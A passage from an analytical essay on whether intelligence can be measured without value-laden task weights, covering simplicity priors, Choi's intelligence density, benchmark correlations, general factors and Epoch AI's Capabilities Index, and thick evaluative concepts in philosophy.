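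### Why the world is easy to learn

Physics might contribute more than frequencies. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016) starts from a puzzle about neural networks, the layered programs behind most modern AI. There are $256^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible pictures with a million pixels in 256 shades of grey. Listing the probability that each one shows a cat would take far more numbers than there are atoms in the universe. Yet networks with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, can tell cats from dogs quite well.

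Their explanation is that the laws of physics produce only a tiny fraction of all imaginable data, and that neural networks are good at almost the same fraction. They illustrate this with a microphone that records the air pressure at $n$ successive moments. With no restrictions, a formula for the probability of each possible recording could need infinitely many parameters. Three facts about physics cut this down:

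- Physical laws usually combine only a few quantities at a time. If the logarithm of the probability involves the pressures at most two at a time, $(n+1)(n+2)/2$ parameters are enough, or 501,501 for a thousand readings.
- Things directly affect only their immediate surroundings, a principle called locality. If only neighbouring readings interact, the number falls to $2n$, or 2,000.
- The laws are the same at every moment, which is a symmetry. The number then falls to 3, however long the recording.

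Complicated things also arise in steps from simpler ones, as atoms form molecules and molecules form cells. Lin and colleagues argue that a network with many layers can retrace these steps one at a time. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a thesis on why deep learning works, develops this idea, and its two key principles are locality and compositionality (the building of wholes from parts).

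These regularities don't always show up in the data an agent receives. Lin and colleagues warn that data from a very simple law generally become complicated if some of the variables are missing, or if an instrument records a scrambled version of them. Two agents with different senses may therefore face problems of very different difficulty in the same place.

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues looked for the same structure in real data sets by using trained networks as compressors. If a network predicts the labels in a data set well, one can store the network and a short list of corrections instead of the labels. For most of the data sets they tried, this took much less space than the labels, which would almost never happen if the labels were random.

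Goldblum and colleagues then tested networks on problems they were not designed for. The researchers turned tables of data, such as records of airline delays and ad clicks, into small images with one pixel per column, and trained an image-recognition network on them. The network predicted new cases well even though the pixels had no meaningful arrangement. The researchers attribute nearly all of this success to a general preference for simple solutions.

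Language models have a similar bias towards simplicity. OpenAI's GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences with longer formulas, and the bias was stronger in larger versions of the model. One simple sequence is 0, 3, 8, 15, which comes from $(2 + i) \times i$. Even untrained GPT-2 models, with random parameters, produced strings that were simpler on average than sequences of coin tosses.

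This is a strong answer to anyone who thinks the No Free Lunch theorem rules out broadly capable learners, but it is weaker support for a natural weighting. People collected all these data sets, and they seldom collect labels they expect nobody could predict. The formulas for the number sequences used only addition, multiplication, whole-number division, the number 2 and the position $i$, so Goldblum and colleagues had also chosen a reference machine. Lin and colleagues likewise describe the data they are explaining as "the data sets we care about". They assume that people care about data such as pictures of cats, and explain why those data sets are learnable.

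### The same room for a bacterium and an engineer

A task consists of a situation and a standard of success, and physics describes only the situation. Müller makes about the strongest possible claim for simplicity as a feature of the world. He argues that if algorithmic probability determines what observers experience next, they will seem to live in an external world with simple, computable laws. In one of his examples, an insect that crawls over the edge of a table will very probably experience falling next, even if it is too stupid to expect this. But that probability does not make falling a failure, since falling would be an escape if a spider were chasing the insect.

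A bacterium in a kitchen sink and an engineer at a workbench in the same kitchen are subject to the same laws of physics, but they have almost no tasks in common.

| Feature of the room | Task for the bacterium | Task for the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar in the water | Swim towards the higher concentration | Wash it away |
| Movement | Keep swimming, because it stops almost at once without effort | Stop a heavy trolley before it hits the wall |
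| Gravity | Almost none, because water carries it | Fix a shelf so that it holds |
| Wiring | None | Find the fault that has put the lights out |
| Temperature | Stay where it is warm enough to divide quickly | Repair the refrigerator so that bacteria can't divide quickly |

The difference in size explains most of the table. Water feels as thick as syrup at the scale of a bacterium, so momentum hardly matters to it, while the engineer has to allow for momentum all the time. Size does not explain the last row, where both tasks concern the same physical quantity but success at one is failure at the other. Further measurement of the kitchen would not show which of them should count towards intelligence.

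One could include both sets of tasks and weight them by how often they arise. Suppose a billion bacteria and one engineer each make one choice a second. System S scores 0.9 at following chemical trails and 0.1 at repairs, while system T scores 0.1 and 0.9. If every choice counts equally, S scores almost exactly 0.9 overall and T almost exactly 0.1. If each creature's choices count in proportion to its mass, the scores reverse, because a billion bacteria together weigh about a milligram and the engineer weighs perhaps 70 kilograms. The number of choices and the masses are both physical facts, but neither is a physical reason to use one weighting rather than the other.

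The choice of place matters as well. Most of the universe is nearly empty space, so weighting situations by volume would give almost all the weight to those in which there is nothing to do. Counting only the Earth's surface, or only places with agents in them, would give more sensible results, but that judgment depends on a view we already hold about which results are sensible.

Physics does narrow the choice of tasks. Neither creature needs to predict a million coin tosses, and no agent will ever meet most of the environments in Legg and Hutter's sum. A measure that gave such tasks much weight would be a poor guide to success anywhere. But very many possible tasks remain, and the disagreements about weighting all concern these.

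### Goals that serve almost any purpose

Perhaps the world supplies goals indirectly. Whatever it wants, an agent such as the bacterium or the engineer will usually do better if it has energy, avoids damage and knows what is around it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this idea instrumental convergence. If certain intermediate goals are useful for nearly every final goal, a measure could give the most weight to those without specifying the final goals.

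This is the most promising way to close the gap, and it explains why some abilities appear in almost everyone's list. Prediction is probably the best candidate for such an ability. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun regards intelligence as predicting the consequences of one's actions and using the predictions to plan. This would normally seem to help with almost any goal in an uncertain world.

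But "useful for nearly every goal" requires a way of counting goals. Suppose a robot faces two doors that lock behind it. The left door leads to one room and the right door to three. If each of the four rooms is equally likely to be the robot's goal, the right door is the better choice three times out of four. If we instead count ten places to stand in the left room as separate goals, without changing the building, there are 13 possible goals, and the right door is better for only three of them.

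The problem gets worse if goals can concern how something happens as well as how it ends. For every goal that rewards gathering energy, there is a reversed goal that punishes it. If both count equally, gathering energy is no more useful on average than wasting it, much as all search methods perform equally well on average in the No Free Lunch theorem. People and animals don't have the reversed goals, but excluding those goals for that reason makes the weighting depend on which goals agents actually have.

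Natural selection is a physical process that favours whatever leaves descendants, so it could supply a weighting, but few people would accept the result as a measure of intelligence. By that standard, the bacterium does extremely well and most of the engineer's repairs count for very little.

Even an intermediate goal that everyone shares does not determine a test. To get energy, the bacterium follows a sugar trail, the engineer buys lunch and a robot finds a socket. Somebody still has to decide how much each task counts, which is the original weighting problem at a smaller scale.

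### Keeping the world and the goals apart

Goertzel worked out the idea of separate weights for goals and environments in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010). In a slightly simplified form, his measure is

$$\Pi(\pi) = \sum_{\mu,\, g} \nu(\mu)\, \gamma(g, \mu)\, V^{\pi}_{\mu, g}$$

where $\nu(\mu)$ is the weight of environment $\mu$, $\gamma(g, \mu)$ is the weight of goal $g$ in that environment, and $V$ is how well agent $\pi$ achieves the goal there. Legg and Hutter's formula gives the two a single weight.

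The weighting of goals can reverse which of two thermostats scores higher. Suppose one thermostat scores 0.9 at warming a room and 0.1 at cooling it, and another scores 0.1 and 0.9. If warming has 80% of the weight among goals, the first thermostat scores 0.74 and the second 0.26. If cooling has 80%, the scores are reversed. The room is the same in both cases, so $\nu$ is the same, and the entire difference comes from $\gamma$.

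Goertzel's measure leaves both sets of weights unspecified, so it is more a framework than an alternative to universal intelligence. Surveys and physics can help set $\nu$, at least after someone has chosen a region and a scale, but they can help set $\gamma$ only by recording what agents actually want.

Even $\nu$ depends on agents. In *Intelligence as Inference or Forcing Occam on the World* (2014), Peter Sunehag and Hutter treat Occam's razor as an instruction instead of a claim about the world. The claim can't be true on every reference machine, so they propose that an agent should look for a machine that makes it true, one on which both its environment and good ways of acting have short programs. The agent then achieves simplicity by finding a suitable language.

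People also force Occam's razor on the world more literally, by making their surroundings simple. The engineer's kitchen has flat walls, right angles, labelled switches and screws in standard sizes because someone wanted it to be easy to use. Roads, alphabets and filing systems are simple for the same reason. Anyone who surveyed the situations that modern people and their machines meet would find a great deal of simplicity, but much of it would reflect earlier people's goals. An agent that could not read labels would find the same kitchen less simple than we do.

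### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

The choice of tasks also underlies a public argument about whether general intelligence exists. In December 2025 LeCun, who was leaving as Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that it does not. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) reports that he thinks people seem general to themselves only because the problems they notice are the ones they can think of, and "there's a lot of problems that we cannot imagine". He also pointed to chess, at which computers easily beat people.

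Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder quotes him as accepting that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he argued that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains come close to this. He found it more remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess than that they play it imperfectly. According to a report on the investor site Webull, LeCun replied that the disagreement was largely about words. He granted that the brain could in theory compute anything, but said it was very inefficient at most problems.

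Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, set out his side at greater length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They say that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human chess player ever, is good at chess for a human but not objectively good at it. They also argue that because people have finite memory, time and attention, they can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems".

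A rough calculation supports this point. A rule that answers yes or no to every combination of $n$ yes-or-no facts must specify $2^n$ answers, and most such rules have no description shorter than the full list. With 47 facts, the list is about $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ bits long, which is more than one common estimate of what all the connections in a human brain can store, so nobody could learn most of these rules.

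But no machine of similar size could learn them either. If every possible rule counts the same, people, dogs and the largest AI systems all score almost exactly zero. By contrast, a laptop with unlimited memory would meet Hassabis's standard and so rank level with a person. The two men seem to agree on most of the facts, and neither way of counting lets us compare how general two systems are. That requires choosing a range of tasks somewhere between everything conceivable and everything people happen to do.

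Goldfeder and colleagues rely on the No Free Lunch theorem to argue that aiming for true generality is not feasible. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Goldblum and colleagues, who say that the theorem should "play no part" in such debates because its assumptions are so unlike real data. Goldfeder and colleagues make a better argument from limited resources. A system that puts all its capacity into folding proteins should usually do that better than a system of the same size that also has to fold laundry. This is a reason to build specialists for important tasks, but it doesn't show which tasks are important.

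One paper proposes replacing general intelligence with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system has it if it can learn to outdo people at anything they can do, and can also learn tasks outside the human range that have utility. The measure is how fast it learns. The paper openly leaves utility undefined, mentions economic value and social agreement as possible definitions, and calls the choice "largely orthogonal" to its argument. But the measure depends on this choice. If one system learns protein folding in a day and laundry in a year, and another does the reverse, the faster learner is the one that is faster at the task that counts for more.

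### A definition with no task weights

One way out is to measure a physical property of the system and leave tasks out of it. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, defines the intelligence density of a system $S$ as

$$\mathcal{I}(S) = \frac{\log N(S)}{C(S)}$$

where $C(S)$ is the length of a full description of the system, in bits, and $N(S)$ is the number of independent outputs it can produce in response to different inputs. Two outputs are independent if knowing one is no help in describing the other. The definition covers any physical system, and Choi compares the quantity to temperature, since everything has some value of it, from rocks to brains.

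Multiplication illustrates what earns a high score under the formula. A system can store the answers in a table, or store the single-digit table and the usual written method for longer numbers. Choi estimates that describing the written method takes about 800 bits in total.

| System | Description, in bits | $\log_2 N$ | Intelligence density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of single-digit products | 700 | 6.6 | 0.009 |
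| Table for numbers of up to two digits | 70,000 | 13.3 | 0.0002 |
| Written method, numbers of up to two digits | 800 | 13.3 | 0.017 |
| Written method, numbers of up to 1,000 digits | 800 | 6,600 | 8.3 |

The table has to grow with the range of questions, so its density falls towards zero, while the method stays the same length, so its density rises without limit. Choi says that a system "knows" a subject if its density rises in this way, and has merely memorised it if its density falls towards zero. The same test applies to a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, in which a machine holds a conversation by looking up a stored reply to everything anyone could say. Even if conversations were limited to 100 words, the machine would need about $10^{403}$ bits, giving it a density of about $10^{-400}$.

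This distinction is real and captures something that people admire in intelligent systems. It also doesn't require a list of goals. Choi answers the objection that intelligence requires goals by saying that the formula measures the capacity that makes achieving them possible.

The problem is that the formula has no term for correctness. Adding a 10-bit final step that increases every answer by 1 makes the written method wrong every time, but lowers its density for 1,000-digit numbers only from 8.3 to 8.2. Choi accepts this and calls such a system a "powerful but poorly calibrated generalizer" rather than unintelligent. A source of random noise also passes the test, since its outputs are independent and never run out. To exclude noise, Choi has to add correctness as a separate requirement.

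By Choi's own account, correctness is always relative to a subject. For example, 1 + 1 is 0 in some number systems, a diagnosis is right or wrong depending on the patient, and a reply in conversation depends on what the listener thinks of it. For matters of taste, Choi allows the measure to depend on the evaluators. So the part of the definition that is free of human interests can't distinguish a working calculator from a broken one. Distinguishing them requires the other part, which takes its standard from outside.

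The physical part involves choices too. A description of a neural network is twice as long if it records each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16, which halves the density. A brain has one density at the level of connections and another at the level of molecules. What counts as a separate output is also a choice. Choi counts 100 outputs for the single-digit table, one for each pair of digits, but some pairs, such as 3 × 4 and 2 × 6, have the same answer, so there are only 37 different answers.

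Choi replies that none of this affects whether the density grows without limit, and that this growth is the real criterion. That is correct for systems like the written method. But the criterion only separates systems that know a subject from those that do not, and Choi puts the addition method, chess programs, language models and human brains all in the first group, so the criterion cannot rank them. The density can rank them, but it puts specialised devices above general ones, because a brain's description is enormous. Choi regards the brain's low density as a consequence of its breadth.

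Comparing systems across subjects reintroduces task weights. Choi adds up the logarithms of the number of outputs in each subject, so a subject counts in proportion to the number of bits needed to specify one of its outputs. Multiplying 1,000-digit numbers adds about 6,600 bits to the total, while choosing the right diagnosis from a list of 10,000 adds about 13, so the multiplication counts 500 times as much. A hospital that used the total to choose between two systems would be accepting that weighting, even though Choi did not set out to value arithmetic above medicine.

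## When the choice of weights does not change the ranking

A hospital choosing between two systems can ignore the dispute about weights if one system is better at every task. It can also ignore most of the dispute if systems that do well at one task nearly always do well at the others. Both conditions occur among real AI systems, but they help least with the systems people most want to compare.

### Better at everything

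One system dominates another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two systems' scores on task $i$ and $w_i$ is the task's weight, the difference between their overall scores is

$$\sum_i w_i\,(a_i - b_i)$$

When the first system dominates, no term in this sum is negative, so it can never rank below the second. But if each system wins on at least one task, anyone can reverse the ranking by moving enough weight onto a task that the losing system wins.

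Dominance is a demanding condition. If two systems were equally likely to win each of ten unrelated tasks, the chance that one would win all ten is 1 in 512. The chance is higher when scores correlate across tasks. For normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.5, it is 2 in 11 for ten tasks and 2 in 101 for a hundred.

People who disagree about weights can often agree on a ranking even when neither system dominates the other. In the example with three tasks, one person could give task 1 a weight of 0.4 and another could give it 0.9. If each split the remaining weight equally between the other two tasks, both would rank system A above system B.

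### The buddy environment

No policy dominates another when the comparison covers all computable environments. Leike and Hutter call a policy Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it, and their Theorem 18 shows that every policy is Pareto optimal, including one that does nothing. Hutter's 2002 proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal therefore does not distinguish AIXI from other policies.

The proof is by contradiction. If some policy $D$ dominates a policy $P$, the two must act differently at some point, or they would earn the same rewards in every environment. So there is a history that both could reach, after which $P$ takes some action $x$ and $D$ takes another. We can build an environment that plays back the observations and rewards of that history, then makes every later reward 1 if the next action is $x$ and 0 otherwise. The two policies earn the same up to that action, and $P$ earns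 more afterwards. $D$ therefore does worse than $P$ in this environment, which contradicts the assumption that $D$ dominates $P$.

Leike and Hutter call this a "buddy environment" because it rewards $P$ and punishes its rival. Suppose $P$ presses "up" forever, while $D$ is an excellent learner that presses "up" twice and then tries "down". The buddy environment rewards whichever agent presses "up" in the third round. A program can run this environment even if no program can compute $P$, because the environment needs only a finite history and one action.

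Leaving out the complicated environments does little to make dominance possible. The buddy environment has finitely many states, so the theorem also holds for much smaller sets of environments. Dominance is possible only if someone excludes buddy environments as pointless, which is a judgement about which tasks matter.

Agreeing on a list of tasks is still easier than agreeing on weights. Two people with different priorities can pool their tasks, and if one system does better on all of them, both people will rank it higher whatever weights they use. This probably works for systems released years apart. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that such models will rank in much the same order on almost any benchmark. But if someone adds a task that the older system does better, the ranking will depend on the weights again.

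### How far correlation protects a ranking

When neither system dominates, two weightings may still agree about most systems because the tests correlate. Suppose that many systems have taken the same tests, that the scores on each test have the same spread, and that every pair of tests correlates at $r$. One person uses the weights $w_i$ and another uses $v_i$, and each set adds up to 1. The correlation between their totals is

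$$\rho = \frac{r + (1-r)\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sqrt{\left(r + (1-r)\sum_i w_i^2\right)\left(r + (1-r)\sum_i v_i^2\right)}}$$

The standalone $r$ in each bracket comes from what all the tests share, which no choice of weights can remove. The terms with $1-r$ come from what is specific to each test, and those in the denominator shrink as the weights spread over more tests. If no weight is negative, $\rho$ is at least $r$.

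Suppose one person averages the first five of ten tests and another averages the last five. The two averages share no tests, so $\sum w_i v_i$ is 0, while each sum of squares is $5 \times (1/5)^2$, or 0.2. The formula reduces to $r / (r + 0.2(1-r))$, which is about 0.92 when $r$ is 0.7 and 0.56 when $r$ is 0.2.

| Correlation between tests | First five against last five | First five against all ten | Pairs of systems that the two halves rank in opposite orders |
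|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 19% |
| 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 13% |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 7% |

The last column assumes that scores are normally distributed. Even when the totals from two sets of weights have a correlation of 0.92, they rank about one pair in eight in opposite orders, mostly pairs that are close together.

Real benchmarks correlate about as strongly as in the third row. Epoch AI compared pairs of benchmarks that had at least five models in common and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for two from different categories. With a correlation of 0.73 between tests, the totals from two separate sets of five tests would correlate at about 0.93.

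Epoch AI warns that these figures depend heavily on which models took the tests. One of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, which almost any test would rank in roughly the same order. Another covers only models released since December 2024.

If $r$ is 0.7, we can treat 70% of the variance on each test as shared and 30% as specific to that test. If we then compare only systems of similar overall strength, so that the shared variance falls from 0.7 to 0.07, the correlation between tests drops to 0.07/0.37, or 0.19, and the formula gives a correlation of only 0.54 between the two halves. The choice of weights therefore makes little difference when comparing this year's model with one from three years ago, but a great deal when comparing this month's leaders.

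### General factors in AI benchmark scores

The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general factor, $g$, lay behind the pattern. In its simplest form, the model is

$$s_{ij} = \lambda_j\, g_i + e_{ij}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the score of person or system $i$ on test $j$, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the test depends on the general factor, and $e_{ij}$ is whatever the factor doesn't explain. At the other extreme, every test measures a separate and unrelated ability. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes that view as the "naive assumption of many leaderboards".

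Researchers usually report the largest share of the variance in the scores that a single dimension can capture. If all $n$ tests correlate equally at $r$, this share is $(1 + (n-1)r)/n$, which is 73% for ten tests correlated at 0.7. A large share is therefore much the same finding as a high average correlation.

Recent analyses of language models all find one large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used scores from Artificial Analysis and found that every test depended strongly on this factor. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used five well-known tests, which cover exam knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programs and graduate-level science. He compares his result with an earlier one by Ilić and Gignac (2024). Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers a wider range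 of tests, including computer use and video.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variance on the first dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, after removing improvement over time | 19 | 5 | 77% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | benchmarks from 2023 or later | about 50% |

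For people, the figure is typically 40% to 60%. The figure for models is inflated because developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, so newer models tend to score higher on every test. Krakauer tested for this by fitting a straight line to each test's scores over time and analysing only how far each model fell above or below it. This lowered the figure from 90% to 77%, so time explains part of the factor but far from all of it.

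Krakauer also argues that the factor peaked and then declined. On four of the tests, its share was 92% among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. He grants that four models are too few to confirm a change. Four models with random, unrelated scores on four tests would typically produce a share of about 60%. When he instead added models to a pool one by one, the share stayed above 90%.

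His evidence for hidden specialisation needs similar caution. After he subtracted the general factor, seven of the ten correlations between tests turned negative, and the average correlation was −0.24. But the factor weighted the five tests almost equally, so the remainders nearly cancel out, which forces an average correlation of about −0.25 whether or not any model specialises. The pairs that stayed positively correlated, such as competition mathematics with graduate science and school arithmetic with programming, are more informative.

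Researchers also disagree about the number of factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites an earlier analysis that found three correlated factors, including comprehension and reasoning, and an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 and settled on a general factor plus a smaller one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

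### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI has turned the correlation into a measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. They assume that model $m$'s score on benchmark $b$ follows an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

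$C_m$ is the model's capability and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty. Scores rise more steeply with capability when $\alpha_b$ is larger. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If $\alpha_b$ is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 88%, and a model one unit below it should score 12%.

Ho and colleagues fitted the curves to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The gaps are manageable because different models were tested on some of the same benchmarks. If one model was tested on benchmarks 1 and 2 and another on benchmarks 2 and 3, their scores on benchmark 2 connect benchmarks 1 and 3.

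The fit doesn't determine where the scale starts or how large its units are, so Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, this choice never changes the order of two models.

This formula weights tasks implicitly, although nobody enters the weights. A model that scores about 50% on a benchmark is on the steep part of the curve, where a small change in capability noticeably changes the score. At 98% the curve is only about a thirteenth as steep. The tests on which a model scores near 50% therefore affect its rating most, and the effective weights differ from one model to the next. They depend on which tasks are hard for AI systems, regardless of how much anyone needs those tasks done.

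They also depend on how people have grouped the questions. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight. Similarly, merging two of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities would change GPT-5's total. People also choose which benchmarks to include. Epoch AI looks for ones that are "diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated, and widely used", where unsaturated means the best models do not yet score near the maximum.

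The index predicts results outside the collection. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, the time a skilled person needs for the tasks the model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation. One test of graduate-level science accounted for 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. An advanced mathematics benchmark accounted for 97%, but on only about ten models.

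### Abilities that do not fit one dimension

Epoch AI found a second, much smaller dimension in its data. Models that rank high on it are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI named the dimension "Claudiness" because the five highest-ranking models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The dimension was only borderline statistically significant, but it fits what is known about Anthropic's priorities. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) also found a similar pattern across most generations of Claude, with signs that the gap in mathematics is closing.

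Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes versions of the index for single fields. Each version keeps the benchmarks' estimated difficulties and slopes but recalculates a model's capability from one field's tests alone, which amounts to setting all the other weights to zero. This can change which model leads. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed Fable by 164 to 167 in software engineering.

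A different collection of tests also changed the order. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 61 on the Artificial Analysis index, level with the older GPT-5.6 Sol and 5 points below Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* lists the nine tests in that index. On the ECI, Astra was ahead of both models. The gaps are small and the two firms run the models differently, so weights may not explain the whole reversal. Still, the formula predicts such a reversal for systems of similar strength.

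Some weaknesses hardly show in an index of existing tests. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a benchmark based on a complex board game and reported that AI systems struggle to learn from experience at it. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record ECI of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch AI's own work and found that none met its standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the index. A high position on the index therefore doesn't guarantee success at a particular job, though this result doesn't show that the ranking is wrong, since the two leaders might also be the best of the six at this work.

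### What a general factor shows

A general factor describes a population of systems, so it can disappear when the population changes. If ten general-purpose systems score 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 on a language test, and each gets the same score on a chess test, the two tests correlate perfectly. Adding ten chess programs that score 1 at chess and 0 at language changes the correlation to −0.2. Analyses of AI benchmarks leave out such programs because they cannot attempt most of the tests. Epoch AI notes that highly specialised models may get a low ECI despite being very capable in their field.

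The choice of tests matters in the same way. Developers train their models to do well on well-known benchmarks, and benchmark designers look for tasks that are difficult but not impossible for current models. The forum post *General capability* describes this by calling benchmarks "substantially endogenous to the models". The data rarely include tests that nobody trains for and no customer has asked about.

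Even a stable factor need not be a single ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that such a factor can arise without any general ability, just because tests draw on overlapping sets of smaller abilities. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small, unrelated abilities, and each test draws on a random 700 of them. Any two tests will share about 490 abilities and so correlate at about 490/700, or 0.7, which is close to the figure for AI benchmarks.

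Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, could also produce the factor. Similarly, the numbers of dentists, buses and bakeries in different towns correlate because they all rise with population, even though they are otherwise unrelated. Ho and colleagues found that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. In three families of Meta's Llama models, ten times as much compute added about 0.4 units of capability on average, while the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 was 0.56. In the earlier analysis with three factors, comprehension correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

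But compute cannot be the whole explanation, because developers have evidently found other ways to raise scores on many tests at once. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability has been falling about sixfold a year, although their estimates range from no fall to a fiftyfold fall.

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and models get better at all of them because customers want them all and developers pay to improve each one. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, and thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence.

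### The realist's reply

A realist, who thinks intelligence is a natural quantity, can answer that scientists rarely know what a quantity is when they first measure it. They notice that different instruments agree and that the readings predict other things, and they explain why later. People trusted air thermometers before the physicist William Thomson defined temperature without reference to air.

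The human evidence for this view is strong. Krakauer reports that general factors from independently constructed sets of tests correlate above 0.95, so the choice of tests matters much less than one might fear. The general factor also predicts education, job performance and health, and researchers have found something like it in mice. For AI, the realist can point to the link between the ECI and time horizons. The realist can also cite Hernández-Orallo, who found that ability on his test based on program complexity correlates at 0.76 with the ECI across twelve models.

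This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses the general factor as an artefact of averaging. It makes the factor a serious candidate for a natural measure, and in one respect the factor is better than the simplicity weighting, because it yields testable predictions. But the evidence for AI is much thinner than the evidence for humans. Time horizons are measured mostly on software tasks, which the index also covers, and twelve models are a small sample.

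Epoch AI suggests a better test, which is to find an unusual task that has not leaked into the training data and see whether scores on it follow the general dimension. They should if that dimension is deep, but not if it is contingent. However, outsiders do not know what models saw in training, so they cannot easily tell which tasks are unusual for a model.

Even if the realist is right that one ability drives most of the variation, measuring intelligence would still require deciding what to do about the rest, a step with no counterpart in physics. In September 2026, a mathematician had reason to prefer GPT-6 Astra and a software engineer had reason to prefer Fable 5.1. A more accurate estimate of the models' general capability would not have made either of them wrong.

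## The case that intelligence is an evaluative concept

The mathematician and the software engineer could agree on every test result and still disagree about which model is more intelligent. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that any measure could settle this disagreement, because "intelligent" is partly a term of approval and people approve of different things. A realist, though, would expect a better measure to settle it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' argument borrows an idea from moral philosophy that some philosophers criticize.

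### Thick and thin concepts

In 1985 the philosopher Bernard Williams called concepts like selfishness "thick" and concepts like wrongness "thin". Someone who calls an act wrong condemns it but reveals almost nothing about what happened, whereas calling it selfish also tells us that a person put their own interests ahead of other people's. Cruelty, courage and tact are thick too, and so are some concepts that have more to do with thinking than with morals, such as gullibility and open-mindedness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, Williams held that the world guides how we apply thick concepts and that these concepts guide action. For example, whether a remark was cruel depends on what someone said and to whom, and its cruelty is normally a reason not to repeat it.

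Many philosophers hold that facts alone never entail a judgement of value. Philippa Foot thought the word "rude" showed otherwise. If a remark causes offence by indicating a lack of respect, which is a fact about it, then it is rude, and calling it rude condemns it. Critics usually reply by applying the same argument to "lewd". An overt sexual display is lewd, and calling it lewd condemns it, yet someone can agree that a dance was an overt sexual display and see nothing wrong with it. The argument about the dance must therefore be flawed, and the argument about the remark has the same form.

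Hilary Putnam used thick concepts to argue against a sharp division between facts and values. If he was right and intelligence is a thick concept, then a claim that one system is more intelligent than another might be both a factual claim and a value judgement, with no way to separate the two.

### McDowell's outsider

Some philosophers analyse a thick concept as a neutral description plus a thin judgement. On this view, "rude" means something like "bad because it causes offence by indicating a lack of respect". Williams and Putnam thought the description and the judgement cannot be separated.

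People who hold this view usually cite an argument John McDowell published in 1981. If some neutral description fit all cruel acts and nothing else, an outsider who didn't share our concern about cruelty could learn it and apply the word "cruel" correctly to new cases. McDowell found this implausible and concluded that there need not be any such description.

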